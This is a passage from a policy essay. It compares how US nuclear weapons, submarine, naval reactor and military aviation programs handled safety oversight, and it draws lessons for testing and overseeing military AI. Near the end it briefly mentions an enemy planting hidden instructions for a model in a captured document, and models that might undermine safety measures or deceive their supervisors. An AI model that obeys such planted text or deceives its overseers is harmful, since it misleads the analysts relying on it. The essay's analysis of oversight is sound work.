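Sagan concluded that the record fitted normal accident theory better. Backups had caused several of the dangerous moments, including the alarm at Volk Field, and the bomber at Thule might have caused another. He credited the military with preventing many accidents, but argued that its good record owed more to luck than the people responsible for it believed.

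### Why errors went unlearned

High-reliability theory depends on organizations learning from small failures before a large one occurs. Sagan found that they often did not, and his explanation bears directly on whether a military could oversee its own AI.

One problem was secrecy, which kept accident data from the engineers working on weapon safety. When Carl Carlson, a Sandia physicist, wrote a study of weapon safety in 1959, the military services were reluctant to give him accident data. He recommended that the Department of Defense report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. By 1967 the military had a list of about 1,000 events. Peurifoy and Stevens, Sandia's leading safety engineers, didn't see it until Schlosser showed it to them decades later, and they were upset by how much they had never heard about.

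Stevens had trouble spreading his findings too. After he retired, he wrote a history of Sandia's safety work and a shortened version for weapons specialists across the government. The Department of Energy raised the shortened version's classification and kept it from many of them, according to the National Security Archive, which published a redacted copy in 2022.

Fear of blame also kept errors hidden. During the Cuban crisis, officers at Malmstrom hurried to get the first Minuteman missiles ready and rigged the launch system so that they could fire the missiles without the usual second launch center. Sagan reports that when investigators came, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. The cheating of 2014 happened at the same base, with the same motive of looking good to superiors. In both cases the officers wanted to be ready, or to seem ready, and honest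 reporting would have counted against them.

Senior officials could be just as unwelcoming. Stevens recalled that when Sandia staff showed them a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, some "reacted so angrily" that their comments "defied reason". They took the display as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. In an earlier exchange, Sandia's staff tactlessly called a new safety device a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no goof-offs.

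Mission pressure affected which risks people noticed. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, wanted a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. He disliked the cords that crews used to pull the bombs' safety pins, mainly because they got in the way of operations. He was right to dislike them, because they helped pull the pins at Goldsboro. Sagan criticizes commanders less for carelessness than for what they remembered. As late as 1988, the command's official history stated that its alert flights had run without incident until 1966, omitting the accidents at Goldsboro and Yuba City.

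Bad news did sometimes get through. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with its shielding and cause a launch. The Navy proposed a fix that Richard Shay, an Atomic Energy Commission official, thought too weak. Walske, at the Pentagon, sided with Shay, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars. Shay, who got a pay raise, worked for a different agency from the people he was criticizing, and a senior official with authority over the Navy backed him.

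### The replies to Sagan

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. He wrote that the Berkeley group had described how some organizations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that good organization makes accidents impossible. He and Rochlin considered the two approaches complementary. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book and thought Sagan had improved his own theory by paying attention to power and interests, since people in charge may accept risks that fall on others.

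Critics of Perrow also have a good argument that his theory is difficult to refute, because he can explain a long safe period by saying that the accident has not come yet. Near misses can also be read in two ways. In 1979 the screens were wrong, and trained officers with independent information found out within minutes. One can take the false alarm as evidence of a fragile system, or the quick response as evidence of a well-run one. Sagan's cases establish that serious errors kept happening and that some recurred, but not how likely any of them was to end in disaster.

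Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A system can do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous, or break down often without hurting anyone. Nuclear engineers had already learned this from the weak link, a component that makes a weapon safe by failing. An AI system that perfectly carries out a badly judged instruction would be reliable but unsafe, and a crew trained only to follow procedure would have no reason to intervene.

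The Berkeley group's later work gives less support to military self-regulation than the group's early reputation suggests. In 1996 La Porte listed conditions that keep organizations reliable over the years, including outsiders who watch closely and have access to credible information about operations. The organizations he most admired had regulators, professional bodies or other groups monitoring them. Nuclear weapons units had few such monitors, and those they had, such as Sandia's engineers, often did not receive the accident reports.

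## What comparisons show: submarines, weapons plants and military aircraft

If La Porte was right that organizations stay reliable partly because well-informed outsiders watch them, programs with such outsiders should do better than programs without them. The US government has run several dangerous technologies besides the bomb, and in each it gave different people the power to stop work. Submarine hulls and naval reactors have very good safety records, while nuclear warhead plants and military aircraft do not. This comparison only partly supports La Porte, because naval reactors have done well although no civilian agency licenses them, and the warhead plants polluted their surroundings while civilians were in charge.

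### Submarine hulls

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. The Thresher was the first of its class and among the most advanced submarines in the world.

The Navy never established the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who later had authority over the technical requirements for submarine safety, described the likely sequence to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During her last shipyard stay, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, and at that rate more than 400 of all the joints would have been. Thresher went back to sea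 anyway.

Navy investigators believe at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Spray shorted out electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created a certification program called SUBSAFE, and it issued the criteria that December. SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine keeps the sea out and can return to the surface if water gets in. It does not cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission, and other programs handle fire, weapons and reactors.

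To certify a submarine, the Navy needs a record of every relevant piece of work, such as a weld or a pressure test, signed by the worker who did it. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, however well the worker did the job. Auditors check a sample of the records and equipment on each submarine. They also inspect the organizations that do the work, including shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.

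Authority over each submarine is divided among a program manager, who handles cost and schedule; a technical authority, which sets the standards and decides on any exceptions; and a safety office, which audits compliance. When a submarine is ready, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two present, and any of them can halt certification over an unresolved problem. A manager whose submarine is six months late cannot excuse a doubtful weld, because only the technical authority, which is not responsible for the schedule, can approve the exception.

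All three work within the same Navy headquarters, so this is a military check, not civilian oversight, but it has the power to stop work.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more since 1963, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, although the program was nearly five years old, and Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have prevented. The Navy's May 2026 report *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) still lists only Thresher and Scorpion as nuclear submarines lost at sea.

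SUBSAFE does not account for the whole difference. The earlier losses include small, primitive boats from the First World War, and submarines would have become safer anyway. But better technology alone did not prevent the loss of Thresher.

Complacency also threatened the program. By the mid-1980s it had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, but audits were turning up discrepancies and certified parts had begun to fail. Reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who treated the standards as goals instead of requirements. In 1985 the Navy made its safety and quality office an independent organization within the submarine directorate. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to the review.

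This is probably the best example of military self-correction in any of these programs, because the Navy acted on small failures before it lost another crew. At training sessions every year, staff now listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2003, Sullivan still worried that further cuts would leave too few experts to check the work. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but gained only 300 overall.

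Congress had also been watching from the start. Navy witnesses appeared before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on four days in 1963 and 1964 to explain the loss of Thresher.

### Naval reactors

Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, began the Navy's reactor program in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. He thought that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", and organized the program accordingly. The program's own account, Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), says that engineers at a small headquarters, known as Naval Reactors, make all the major technical decisions about design, maintenance and training. They also post representatives at the shipyards and laboratories to watch the work.

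Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure existed as well as how to follow it. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor before they join a ship, where they must qualify again. Officers must also complete a course at headquarters before they take command of a nuclear-powered ship. The reactors are small and fairly simple, and they adjust to sudden changes without an operator having to act at once.

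When Rickover retired in 1982, a presidential order set out the program's powers, and Congress later wrote them into law. The director serves for eight years, as the current one, Admiral Houston (2024), told a Senate subcommittee. A director who expects to stay that long will probably still be responsible years later for the reactors he approves in his first year. He is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, which gives him a second source of authority if the Navy presses him to hurry.

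The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, does not license naval reactors. Its guidelines on radiation from power plants do not apply to the Navy either, but Mueller and colleagues use them for comparison and report that the Navy's figures are well below them. Federal limits on airborne radioactivity do apply to the Navy.

By August 2025 the program had operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years, all of which it counted as safe, according to The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. This is much stronger statistical evidence than 32 bomber and missile accidents. If no reactor has had a serious accident, the 3/n bound puts the chance of one below about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year. At that upper limit, the 97 reactors in use at the end of 2024 would have a serious accident about once every 26 years,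 so the record alone does not prove that the risk is tiny.

The Navy also publishes an annual report on its radioactive releases. In 2025 its own staff took 1,306 sediment samples from harbors that nuclear-powered ships use and found no detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance that escapes from the ships' reactors. A Department of Energy laboratory checks samples from every harbor at least once a year, and some states do their own monitoring, but the Environmental Protection Agency last reported on such harbors in 2005.

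Naval Reactors is the strongest evidence for the claim that military safeguards could replace civilian regulators. This military organization set and enforced its own standards and avoided disaster for 70 years. NASA, a civilian agency, turned to it for help, and in May 2003, three months after the shuttle Columbia broke up, Naval Reactors trained 45 senior NASA managers, using the decision to launch Challenger as a case study. That October, the director of Naval Reactors told Congress about its safety culture, according to a summary of Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*.

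But the program has always had to deal with outsiders who can refuse it access. Its ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and their hosts could turn them away after a serious leak. Anyone with the right detector can test harbor mud for radioactivity, so the Navy would have trouble hiding a large leak. It therefore has a strong practical reason to prevent leaks.

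Rickover could also be conservative. The Navy sent two reactor designs to sea in the 1950s, one cooled by pressurized water and the other by liquid metal. It chose pressurized water and has used it in every nuclear warship since. A military AI program could copy the eight-year term and the strong headquarters, but it would struggle to keep one basic design for decades, because AI developers replace their best models within months.

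The loss of Thresher also showed that separate programs can each meet their own safety standards while the combined system kills people. The reactor shut down, as it should after an electrical fault, but the crew needed its power to drive the submarine to the surface.

### Nuclear weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, both civilian agencies, owned the plants that made plutonium and warheads, and hired contractors to run them. The plants operated in secret, under pressure to produce weapons, and for about 40 years almost nobody outside checked whether they obeyed environmental and health laws. According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, this allowed serious problems to build up at sites from Washington state to South Carolina. By the 1980s journalists were reporting contaminated air, soil and water, and safety violations involving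 radioactive materials.

The best-known examples were the Hanford site in Washington, which made plutonium, and the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which shaped it into warhead parts. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, which the government owned, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The raid suggests that the Department of Energy supervised its contractors poorly.

Supporters of military custody can fairly point out that civilians ran these plants, while the Navy ran the submarines. Civilian ownership did not make the plants safe, because the officials who judged safety also had to deliver the warheads. The harm was also harder to see, since contaminated groundwater can spread for years before anyone outside the plant notices, whereas the Navy knew within hours that Thresher had sunk. The people who design and manage submarines often share the risk by going on sea trials, and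 civilians died aboard Thresher. The weapons plants put their neighbors at risk without giving them a say in the work.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to provide independent oversight of the Department of Energy's weapons plants. The law calls for five experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The board can investigate and issue recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The department must respond publicly to each recommendation, but it may refuse to follow it. AllGov's undated profile of the board says the department had never formally rejected a recommendation, which suggests that publicity and expertise can have some influence even without enforcement powers.

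The board is the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. The review also notes that bad relations among the members had earlier made the board less effective, though it had since fixed most of those problems.

The board now has too few members for a quorum. It needs three, and it fell below that number in January 2025 when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Acting chair Thomas Summers left in October 2025 when his term ended. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 stops members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expire. Summers could have stayed to preserve a quorum, but the board no longer had one, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons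 Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* points out.

That left Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board also loses the ability to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. Its staff can still inspect and advise, but the department no longer has to answer them in the same way. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

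Her staff kept watching the plants when the government ran out of funding for fiscal year 2026. The DNFSB (2026) wrote to the energy secretary that his department had furloughed most of its nuclear security agency's federal employees for the first time in recent history, while contractors continued nuclear work.

The department then began to restrict what the board could see. In July 2025 the board had told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. On March 10, 2026, senior department officials issued a memorandum of "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the board. By April the department's office at the former nuclear test site in Nevada was citing the memorandum to refuse information, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In July Lee (2026) told Congress that the department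 had explicitly denied eight requests in six months.

Some of the denials took away access that the board had held for years. According to Lee's letter, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2026), the restrictions had prevented a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The department relies on these testers to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity, which strong links guard against inside a finished weapon. According to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), the board also lost access to schedules of highly hazardous work, operational databases and unredacted reports from senior officials.

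The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access", but it also lets the energy secretary deny some requests. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted access, and Congress responded by limiting the secretary's power to refuse.

In August 2026, under an initiative called Project Velocity, the department revised 46 directives that govern its laboratories and plants and cancelled four others. It described this as a move from compliance with procedures to accountability for results. In a letter of November 20, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate, because the changes might weaken safety protections and end standardized reporting of injuries and accidents. Lee had already complained that the department was withholding many draft safety directives from her staff.

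These restrictions are too recent to show up in accident figures, but they show how easily an outside check can weaken without anyone abolishing it. The president can leave seats empty, and the department under review controls the information. A law creating a similar board for AI could let members serve until their successors take office and let the board go to court when an agency refuses access.

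### Military aircraft

Military aviation has no equivalent of Naval Reactors or the SUBSAFE certificate. After a run of fatal crashes, Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety to find the causes. Its final *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counted 224 deaths, 186 lost aircraft and $11.6 billion in losses between fiscal years 2013 and 2020.

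Marine Corps Times (2020) reported that the commission found committed people on the flight lines but blamed too few flying hours, shortages of parts, a relentless pace of operations, administrative distractions and weak oversight. The commission asked Congress to stop funding the services through short-term budget extensions. It also proposed a joint safety council that would report to the deputy defense secretary, who is a civilian but works inside the department. In *Chairman Cody Opening Statement to HASC Readiness Subcommittee*, the commission's chairman, Cody (2020), thanked the services for unlimited access to their units, personnel and safety data. The Department of Energy has given its safety board much less access.

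Access did not bring quick improvement, at least in the Army. In fiscal year 2024 the Army had 15 flight accidents of the most serious type, which kill or permanently disable someone or cause more than $2.5 million in damage. That was 1.90 for every 100,000 flight hours, its highest rate since 2007. The figures come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent civilian agency that investigates accidents. One year's rate is weak evidence, since chance alone can easily move a total of 15 up or down by four. But the average Army aviator's flying experience had fallen by 300 hours between 2013 and 2023, and the commission had already warned about too little flying.

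The NTSB was investigating the January 29, 2025 collision between an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route, and its crew had told the control tower that they had the airliner in sight, though they had probably not identified it.

Investigators put much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian agency that regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. It had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route as its own rules required, and ignored warnings from controllers. This seriously weakens the case that a civilian regulator is enough. But the FAA was judging a route it had drawn and traffic it was directing, much as the Department of Energy once judged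 its own plants.

The Army had failed to make sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be. Department of Defense rules also called for programs to monitor recorded flight data, but they let a service opt out if the cost outweighed the benefit. An Army official testified that monitoring was an "unfunded requirement". As a result, the helicopter's brigade had no way to detect that its pilots regularly flew too high on the Washington routes.

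The pilots did not report it either, and none of those the investigators interviewed remembered filing a hazard report. In the year before the crash, the brigade's safety manager received five reports of near misses from the battalion. Three were about wildlife, one was about parts left open on the ground, and one was about an off-duty event. A company safety officer told investigators that he had "a pretty easy job". He spent about 80 percent of his time on occupational health.

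An Army inspection in November 2024, two months before the collision, rated the battalion's safety management 94 percent compliant. Before the flight, officers had lowered its risk rating from "medium" to "low". Commanders are responsible for both the mission and the safety program, and safety officers advise them. A SUBSAFE safety office can hold up a submarine, but the brigade's arrangements gave its safety manager no similar power over flights.

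The NTSB could examine the brigade closely because an airliner was involved. Congress has charged it with investigating civil aviation accidents, as its chair explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). When a military helicopter crashes alone, the service normally investigates itself. The NTSB made eight recommendations to the Army and 33 to the FAA, but cannot compel either to follow them. It also listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier NTSB recommendations as a contributing factor in the crash.

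### What separates the good records from the bad

| Program | Who could stop the work | Openness | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine hulls (SUBSAFE) | Program manager, technical authority or safety office, all inside the Navy | Little to the public, but safety staff see the work records | 16 submarines lost in 1915–1963; one since, without a certificate |
| Naval reactors | A director with an eight-year term who answers to two departments | Secret designs, yearly public reports on radioactivity | More than 7,700 reactor-years, which the program counts as safe |
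| Nuclear weapons plants | The department that needed the warheads; since 1988 a board can advise it | Secret for four decades; the board's access shrank in 2026 | Widespread contamination by the 1980s |
| Military aircraft | Commanders who also answer for the mission | Crashes are public, but crews report few near misses | 224 deaths and 186 aircraft lost in fiscal years 2013–2020 |

The programs with good records gave technical experts the power to stop work and protected them from pressure to deliver. Whether those experts were military or civilian seems to have mattered less. Secret programs could also be safe if the people responsible for safety could see everything. SUBSAFE auditors get the records they need, while Sandia's engineers never saw most of the accident reports on the weapons they had designed. A military AI program could therefore do well without public scrutiny if it had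 a strong internal authority, but the Navy created one for its submarine hulls only after a disaster.

Four cases cannot prove this explanation, and the programs also differ in size, funding and type of risk. The Navy had 69 nuclear submarines at the end of 2025, and a small fleet is easier to supervise closely than thousands of aircraft. Military pilots have to practice flying low at night, which no airline asks of its crews. SUBSAFE is famous because it worked, and an internal safety program that failed quietly would be less likely to attract attention. Most of the figures on submarines and reactors come from the Navy.

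These hazards were also physical, and engineers understood them. Water pressure rises predictably with depth, so designers can calculate what a pipe joint must withstand, and the workers who tested Thresher's joints could tell a sound one from a bad one. SUBSAFE let the Navy insist on checks that its engineers already knew how to make. An AI developer can copy the three separate authorities, but no agreed standard yet exists for what they should certify.

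## What test programs show about AI-enabled weapons

The armed forces already have a process for testing whether new weapons work, and AI-enabled weapons are supposed to go through it. Congress assigned part of that process to an office separate from the people who buy the weapons. If the process works for AI, the military has a standard for certifying it, and the case for doing without civilian regulators becomes much stronger.

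### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

A new weapon goes through two main rounds of tests. In developmental testing, the program building it checks whether the parts meet their specifications. In operational testing, a separate test agency within the service has ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as it can arrange.

The second round matters because equipment can meet its specifications and still fail when its users operate it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes such a case in the military's electronic health records. Medical staff could register patients and record their care, but the billing process as a whole did not work. Front-desk staff had too little training and often missed details that the billing software needed.

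The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the second round. It approves test plans for the most important programs, sends staff to watch the tests, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 test plans and published evaluations of 28 systems. It can reject a test plan, but its evaluation of a system is only advice. The Defense Department had finished installing the health records system at its major medical facilities almost a year before DOT&E reported the billing problem.

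Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because lawmakers wanted someone other than the buyers to judge whether weapons worked. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun had failed tests, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). DOT&E falls somewhere between an internal check and civilian oversight. It answers directly to Congress, but it is part of the department that buys and uses the weapons, and it cannot stop a program.

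### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and in automatic mode the system can fire unless the crew intervenes. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had been testing, using and upgrading it for about two decades.

On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2 another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

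The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published its review in January 2005. It judged that Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The batteries also had poor links to other units that knew which aircraft were in the sky.

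The board also criticized the Army for running Patriot largely automatically and training crews to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow, but Iraq launched few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

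When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles 4,000 to 1, even a classifier that mistakes only 1 aircraft in 1,000 for a missile would produce four false targets for every real one. A test with equal numbers of aircraft and missiles would not reveal this problem, because the software would classify 99.9 percent of the aircraft correctly.

A bigger test might not have revealed the danger either. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n bound, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than that. Many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the rate per encounter was higher and the necessary test smaller. It would still have been far larger than any service could afford.

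Investigators could at least trace each Patriot mistake to rules that people had written, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

### Why the tests do not suit frontier models

Testers normally begin with a weapon's mission and list the targets, weather and enemy actions it has to cope with. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, might be used to summarize intelligence reports, write computer code and suggest targets, so no such list could be complete. Testers also could not list all the ways the model might fail. For example, an enemy might hide instructions to it in a document that he expects American analysts to capture and feed to the model.

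Engineers who have flown a missile at two speeds can usually predict how it will fly at the speeds in between. The Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that machine learning has no underlying theory to connect test results in this way, and that a small change in the input can change the output drastically. The page also calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" because developers keep changing the systems.

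The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It advises programs to involve testers from the start of development and to supplement trials with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can and cannot do. It leaves the special problems of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to a later edition.

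The rules for operational tests have the same gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets sensible requirements for simpler AI, such as keeping a test set that developers never see and that includes unusual cases. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department promises to extend it when test methods mature.

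Generative models are still subject to testing, because the general rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) apply to systems the department acquires, whether or not they contain AI. But the manual gives testers no procedure for the frontier models that worry people most.

AI gets little attention in DOT&E's 2025 annual report, which lists it with hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons among the technologies that testers must keep up with. DOT&E warns that the department needs more people skilled in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems, and says it sent Congress a report on how well AI systems survive attack. None of the programs in the annual report's index is a general-purpose AI model. One DOT&E research program is using reinforcement learning to improve missile warning on aircraft, although DOT&E's manual has no procedure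 for testing that technique.

### Thirty days of evidence

The department now aims to give its forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If developers replaced each model after 30 days, testers would have at most 30 days to collect evidence about it.

Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use to limit how often safety equipment may fail when it is needed. The 3/n bound gives the number of failure-free trials that would support each level at 95 percent confidence. The last row adds the accident limit for nuclear weapons.

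| Standard | Highest permitted failure rate | Trials without a failure | Trials per day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| Level 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Warhead in an accident | 1 in 1 million | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |

A unit that ran one realistic field exercise a day could support only the loosest level. An automated test could put 100,000 questions a day to a model, but someone has to know the right answer to each question, and the questions have to resemble those that soldiers will ask under fire.

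Testers who need all 30 days finish just as the replacement arrives. If they find a failure on day 20 and the developers retrain the model to fix it, the first 20 days of results are weaker evidence about the retrained model that soldiers receive.

Successive versions of a model have a lot in common, so testers can reuse their questions and give some weight to old results. How much weight is a matter of judgment, and the department's guidebook warns that rapid changes make it hard to generalize from any particular test. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggests adapting the safety rules for tests of uncrewed machines, because a drone crash endangers fewer people than a crewed aircraft crash. Testers could then run more trials in the same time.

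The department's answer is to continue testing after troops have the system. That is reasonable for software that sorts supply requests, but it would be a large departure from nuclear practice, which requires approval before troops take custody of a weapon.

### Are military standards stricter than the AI industry's?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, believe that the military already has better standards and is letting AI companies weaken them. They say defense engineers start from a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate, then show that a particular system stays below it in a particular use. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

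AI companies, they argue, use the same terms for something weaker. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. The companies' safety cases claim, for example, that a model will not try on its own to undermine safety measures. Such claims come with no failure rate or defined setting, so testers cannot show whether a system meets them. "Red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model, has the same weakness if nobody has specified what the model is for.

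This criticism is largely right about the standards as written. A test can show that a system fails to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. The advice to test a specific use also makes the endless range of possible tasks more manageable. A department that wants a model to translate intercepted radio messages can test it on such messages, in the right dialects, and forbid other uses.

The military's weapons often reach operational testing with serious faults, however strict its standards are. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found only 4 of the 11 systems it could assess to be operationally effective, and 3 of 13 to be suitable, meaning reliable, safe and usable enough for service. Over the previous nine years, the shares were 53 percent for effectiveness and 48 percent for suitability. Most of these failures had nothing to do with accidents, and one year's sample is small. DOT&E rated the testing itself fully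 adequate in only 16 of 26 cases, partly because the services had fielded some systems before operational tests.

Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate how much safety limits come from broad democratic deliberation. That account may fit civilian nuclear power, but the one-in-a-million limit for warheads came from a Pentagon-led committee. The scale in their paper is a general engineering standard, not a military one.

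Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than a person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Defenders of military AI can reply that tired Patriot crews also kill people by mistake, and that holding back a system with half their error rate would lead to more deaths. This argument depends on knowing the AI's error rate in combat, which the tests struggle to establish. They cite an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Despite these flaws, its average error might have looked acceptable on an easy test.

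The argument is weakest where it dismisses concerns about a model's aims as speculation. Safety standards for a radio translator would not show whether the underlying model might deceive its supervisors or help a thief make a biological weapon. The companies' broad evaluations are vague, but they at least test for such dangers. A military tester would need both standards for specific uses and broad evaluations of the model.

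### Cutting the testing office

Khlaaf and Myers West's other claim, that the standards are weakening, gained support soon after they wrote. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in June 2026.

Two sets of staffing numbers come from this audit. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports a cut from 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The staffing table that GAO published adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The most likely explanation for the 37-post difference between the starting figures is that the table leaves out two directorates that the reorganization abolished. One of them, according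 to Military Times, dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The 45 posts in January were about half the table's May 2025 total, or a little over a third of the 126.

The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after ranging between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because their tests were complete or the department had cancelled or merged them. DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention, including a chemical weapons detector that had given false alarms and overheated. It dropped the detector in July 2025 because its development had stabilized, before the Army had finished retesting the fixes.

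DOT&E's staff shrank proportionally more than its list of programs. The office had two or three programs for each civilian post before the order, depending on the staffing figure used, and almost four in January 2026. Staff told the auditors that they were handling programs outside their expertise. In August 2025 DOT&E was too short-staffed to send anyone to observe a cybersecurity test of the military's office software.

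Coverage was thinnest for the rapid-acquisition route, which lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests. A service in a hurry to adopt AI would have a strong reason to choose it.

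Hegseth's memorandum justified the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant functions, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. He later defended the wider policy by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are in danger in the meantime. In December 2025, GAO also criticized the department's test policies for not consistently involving testers early, so the system did need reform.

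The benefits are hard to verify, however. GAO's summary of the 2026 audit says the reorganization streamlined some processes but gives no figure for time saved. Senator Warren's office complained in August 2026 that the department had produced no analysis to justify the reorganization, and asked who had calculated the $300 million. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of the office. The auditors described a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times points out that they confirmed no case of this.

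Khlaaf and Myers West blamed AI companies and their allies for lowering defense standards. But this order came from the defense secretary, the civilian who heads the armed forces, and it affected weapons of every kind. Civilian control of the military worked as designed, and it weakened independent review.

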